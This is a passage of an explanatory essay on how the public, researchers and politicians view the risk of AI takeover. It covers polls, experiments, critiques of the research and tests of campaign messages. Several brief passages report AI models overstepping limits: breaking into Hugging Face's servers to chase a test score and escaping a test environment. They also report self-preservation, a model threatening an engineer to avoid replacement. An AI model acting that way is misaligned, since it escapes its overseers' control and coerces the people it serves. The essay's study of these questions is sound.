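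Gallup's surveys also show that attitudes to AI have become more negative, but they don't show that fear of a takeover caused the change. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement. Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and nearly eight in ten expect it to reduce the number of jobs, as Semafor reported. In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between two descriptions of AI. The first was that AI is the latest in a long line of useful technologies, and the second was that it is very different from earlier ones and "threatens to harm humans and society". BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reported that 49% chose each. People could choose the second description because they worry about scams or because they expect extinction.

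### The answer depends on the question

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Set beside the other surveys, it shows how far the apparent level of worry depends on what pollsters ask:

| Question, in brief | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% extremely or very important |
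| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% include AI |

One person can give all of these answers. Denise's brother, who sends her the robot videos, wants the government to keep AI under control. He is somewhat concerned about extinction but thinks it unlikely, and he votes based on rent and health care. A campaigner could count him among the worried 45%, and an AI company among the 94% who have other priorities.

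Some of the difference comes from the word "concerned." People can think extinction very unlikely and still be concerned about it because the stakes are so high.

Small changes in the subject of a question can also produce odd results. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. The first question covered AI as well as other technologies, such as nuclear weapons, so its figure should have been at least as high. The four-point gap may be chance, or the word "AI" may bring to mind a scenario that "a technology" doesn't.

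Two survey questions about whether AI will surpass human intelligence give a clearer example. Android Central (2025) reported that 61% of the 1,770 adults in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". About five months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or probably would be eventually.

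The two shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the public, give or take sampling error, must have changed their minds or accepted two incompatible claims. Some may have changed their minds as AI improved. But people also tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, and the October statement combined a claim that almost everyone accepts (AI will improve) with one that many dispute (it will never surpass us). Someone who agreed with the first half may have paid little attention to the second.

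Concern about AI looks smaller again when people have to choose between dangers. In June 2025, 43% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In August, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

Open questions leave room for only one or two worries. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. Malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) came up more often.

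Karanam calls this finding a corrective to media hype about extinction. It does show that most researchers don't think of extinction first, but the 97% who named other concerns don't necessarily consider the risk negligible. A researcher who named misinformation may also think extinction has a 5% chance, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Some people doubt that polls on extinction measure beliefs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* argued that people asked about an unfamiliar idea give answers that are easy to sway and don't affect how they vote. Steady poll results don't refute this, because even if everyone answered by tossing a coin, about half would say they were concerned every time. A pollster would have to question the same people twice to find out whether individuals keep their opinions. Another commenter replied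 that the results at least suggest what might happen if AI became a more prominent issue.

### Do stories of doom distract from present-day harms?

People who study bias, surveillance or the power of technology companies often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from those subjects. The argument is reasonable because attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee has limited time, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both preventing a takeover and helping people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm.

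Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Others read about present-day harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits.

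Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of a catastrophe but no less concerned about discrimination, which suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. Participants remained much more worried about present-day harms, including biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe.

YouGov's poll from spring 2026 fits this result. Respondents rated their concern about a random selection from 15 other possible effects of AI. Deepfakes and the loss of privacy each concerned 81%. The least worrying of the 15, the reinforcement of social biases, concerned 65%, which is 20 points more than extinction did.

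The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias, but they didn't test the effects on news coverage, funding or laws. A survey respondent can worry about both dangers, while an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. Participants also saw the headlines only briefly, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. Emma Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

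Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think the distraction is real in politics. They note that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from future models. Critics said such proposals steered the American debate towards speculative threats. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

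These examples show that extinction had entered political debate, but not that it displaced other concerns about AI. Showing that would require evidence of what politicians would have done otherwise. The evidence from late 2023 is mixed. The Biden administration's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. A few days later, the British government's AI Safety Summit devoted most of its sessions on risk to catastrophic dangers, on the grounds that other national and international processes were already dealing with the rest.

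### "It's just science fiction"

Another way to dismiss the fear of takeover is to point out where people got it. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Machines taking over is the plot of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.
2. People who fear a takeover got the idea from films like these.
3. Therefore nobody needs to take the fear seriously.

The argument has a gap between its second and third steps. Arguments often have such gaps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast had said about AI risk, using language models to break each argument into its premises and infer any that the speaker had left unstated. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise.

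The film argument fails because where someone heard an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Its unstated premise would have to be something like "ideas that people get from fiction are false", but plenty of people first heard about asteroid impacts from the film *Armageddon*, and asteroids have hit the Earth.

A more modest premise works better: if films explain why people are worried, their worry is not evidence of danger. A rule from probability theory shows how much follows from this:

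odds after seeing the poll = odds before × (chance of so much worry if the danger is real ÷ chance of so much worry if it isn't).

Suppose someone thinks AI takeover has a 5% chance and then learns that 45% of Americans are concerned about extinction from AI. If films would have produced the same level of concern whether or not the danger was real, the poll isn't evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 5%. The influence of films is therefore a good reason not to raise an estimate because of a poll, but it is no reason to lower one. The same reasoning applies to people who treat *The Terminator* as a prophecy. James Cameron was making an action film, so its resemblance to something in the news is poor evidence that the rest of the plot will follow.

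The second step is also doubtful. Films have clearly supplied many of the pictures people use, but the still images of Skynet and Ultron had no detectable effect on attitudes by themselves. Bostrom's paperclip argument also doesn't depend on any film. It describes a machine that kills without malice, so showing that Skynet's malice is absurd doesn't refute it.

Films can still distort people's judgment. People tend to think that vivid events are more likely, so those who can easily picture a robot war may overestimate its likelihood. Films can also make people underestimate the danger, as may have happened with the students in Budapest who put it a century off or became more positive about AI because the films seemed so exaggerated. Jokes about robot overlords may have a similar effect, though nobody has measured it.

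The sceptics on Fridman's podcast mostly gave other reasons. Koçak and colleagues sorted 209 conclusions about existential risk into 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral ones. Ten optimistic speakers argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others said that AI would have no motive to harm anyone, because people design it and it lacks the drives that evolution gave to living things. The most common pessimistic argument, from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. All of these are claims about technology, and their strength does not depend on films about robots.

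Koçak and colleagues then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the disagreements that didn't simply follow from another disagreement:

| Subject of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% |
| What will happen | 26% |
| What is true now | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 11% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both want humanity to survive, but they disagree about how quickly AI will develop and whether people could recover from a mistake. New evidence could change either view. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, giving people time to develop countermeasures, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks another system's attempts at persuasion as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that permanently controlling a system that can modify itself is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine,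 and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

Fridman's guests can't represent the public, because he chooses people who have something to say about technology. He is unlikely to invite someone who thinks "that's just a film" and has nothing more to say. The episodes also run from 2018 to early 2026, so some guests who saw no near-term path to superintelligence spoke years before ChatGPT. The language models seem to have extracted the arguments well, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked.

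### What critics find wrong with the research

Bareis and colleagues make a better case for scepticism. They mention that takeover scenarios sound like science-fiction blockbusters, but they mainly object that researchers build such scenarios without defending their assumptions. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. They then removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly about existential risk, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

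Many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often citing the Turing test or games in which a machine plays against a human. Bareis and colleagues argue that this comparison presents AI as a rival from the start. Other papers described loss-of-control scenarios that depend on AI becoming conscious. One predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality", and another set the boundary between the short and long term at the point when AI becomes conscious.

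That criticism doesn't apply to every argument for concern. The paperclip machine doesn't need to be conscious, just as a chess program doesn't need to feel ambition to win. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers while pursuing a test score, and it was clear that they had escaped their test environment whether or not they were aware of anything.

The reviewers' complaint about missing people and institutions is harder to answer. They found little discussion of who owns AI systems, what infrastructure the systems depend on, or how companies and governments would behave. A takeover would require someone to build the system, someone to connect it to things that matter, and everyone else to fail to stop it. A paper that goes straight from "more intelligent than humans" to "in control" leaves out most of these steps. Anthropic's models reached real companies because of a set-up mistake,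 the kind of detail that a theory about intelligence alone would not include. People who take the possibility of takeover seriously therefore have as much reason as the sceptics to study how companies run their tests.

Bareis and colleagues note that people usually calculate a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a 0.001% chance gives 80,000. There are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to estimate the probability, so a writer can change the answer a thousandfold by assuming a different number. But uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the probability is zero. Reassuring assumptions, such as that people will always notice a problem in time, also need evidence.

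The review by Bareis and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so they may have missed some of the best and worst arguments. Their search also ended before the blackmail experiment and the break-ins of 2026. They say these futures can be neither proved nor disproved. That may be true of a whole takeover scenario, but researchers can test parts of one, such as whether a model will threaten an engineer to avoid replacement.

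Their account of politics is less convincing. They say the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But they also call Andreessen an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster, and Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted calls to slow its development.

### Why worried people may do nothing

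The headline of The Argument's article claims that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care". The poll does show a wide gap between expecting a disaster and making it a political priority. In all, 27% thought extinction was likely, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both:

- Of the voters who thought extinction likely, about 2 in 27, or 7%, put AI in their top two.
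- Of all the other voters, about 4 in 73, or 5%, did the same.

Rounding makes both figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to people's priorities. "Don't care" is still too strong, because people had only two choices, and someone who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living and health care first while caring a good deal about AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

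*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction may not move people to act. People avoid reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth. An ability that doubled every year would be 1,024 times as great after ten years, but someone who expected the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict 11 times. Finally, people engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films offer a substitute for that experience, but Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that films lead people to associate the subject with superhero villains instead of policy.

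They then tested which warnings people found most persuasive. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and people chose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly precise ranking.

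Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but it measures only relative appeal. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition after reading about extinction and 12% after reading any of the other messages. Extinction would come last even though it was nearly as effective as the rest. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign petitions or contact politicians, but they didn't count any signatures or letters. They also didn't test which of the three psychological explanations, if any, was right.

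Jobs were the strongest theme, and people in focus groups cared deeply about them, but they rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers have an interest in the result. Trippenbach and Scala are campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper recommends the kind of communication strategy that campaign organisations carry out. But they also say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and the finding is more credible because it goes against their own experience.

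It is less clear that their strategy would reduce the risk they worry about most. They hope campaigns about jobs and children will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for stronger regulation in general. Parents alarmed about chatbots might instead get an age limit, which would do nothing to prevent a takeover. Public interest in regulation does seem to respond to stories about present-day harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports connected chatbots with suicides.

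Politicians reacted quickly to Coxon's posts in September 2026, which suggests that warnings about loss of control can get a political response. In AP-NORC's survey later that month, about as many people called human control of AI a high priority for the government as said the same of protecting workers. That is more support for human control than the message test suggested, although respondents could rate both as important without choosing between them.

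Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a film that changed public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many had lived through the Second World War. No AI system has destroyed a city, so on their account viewers of a film about AI takeover would have much less history to relate it to.
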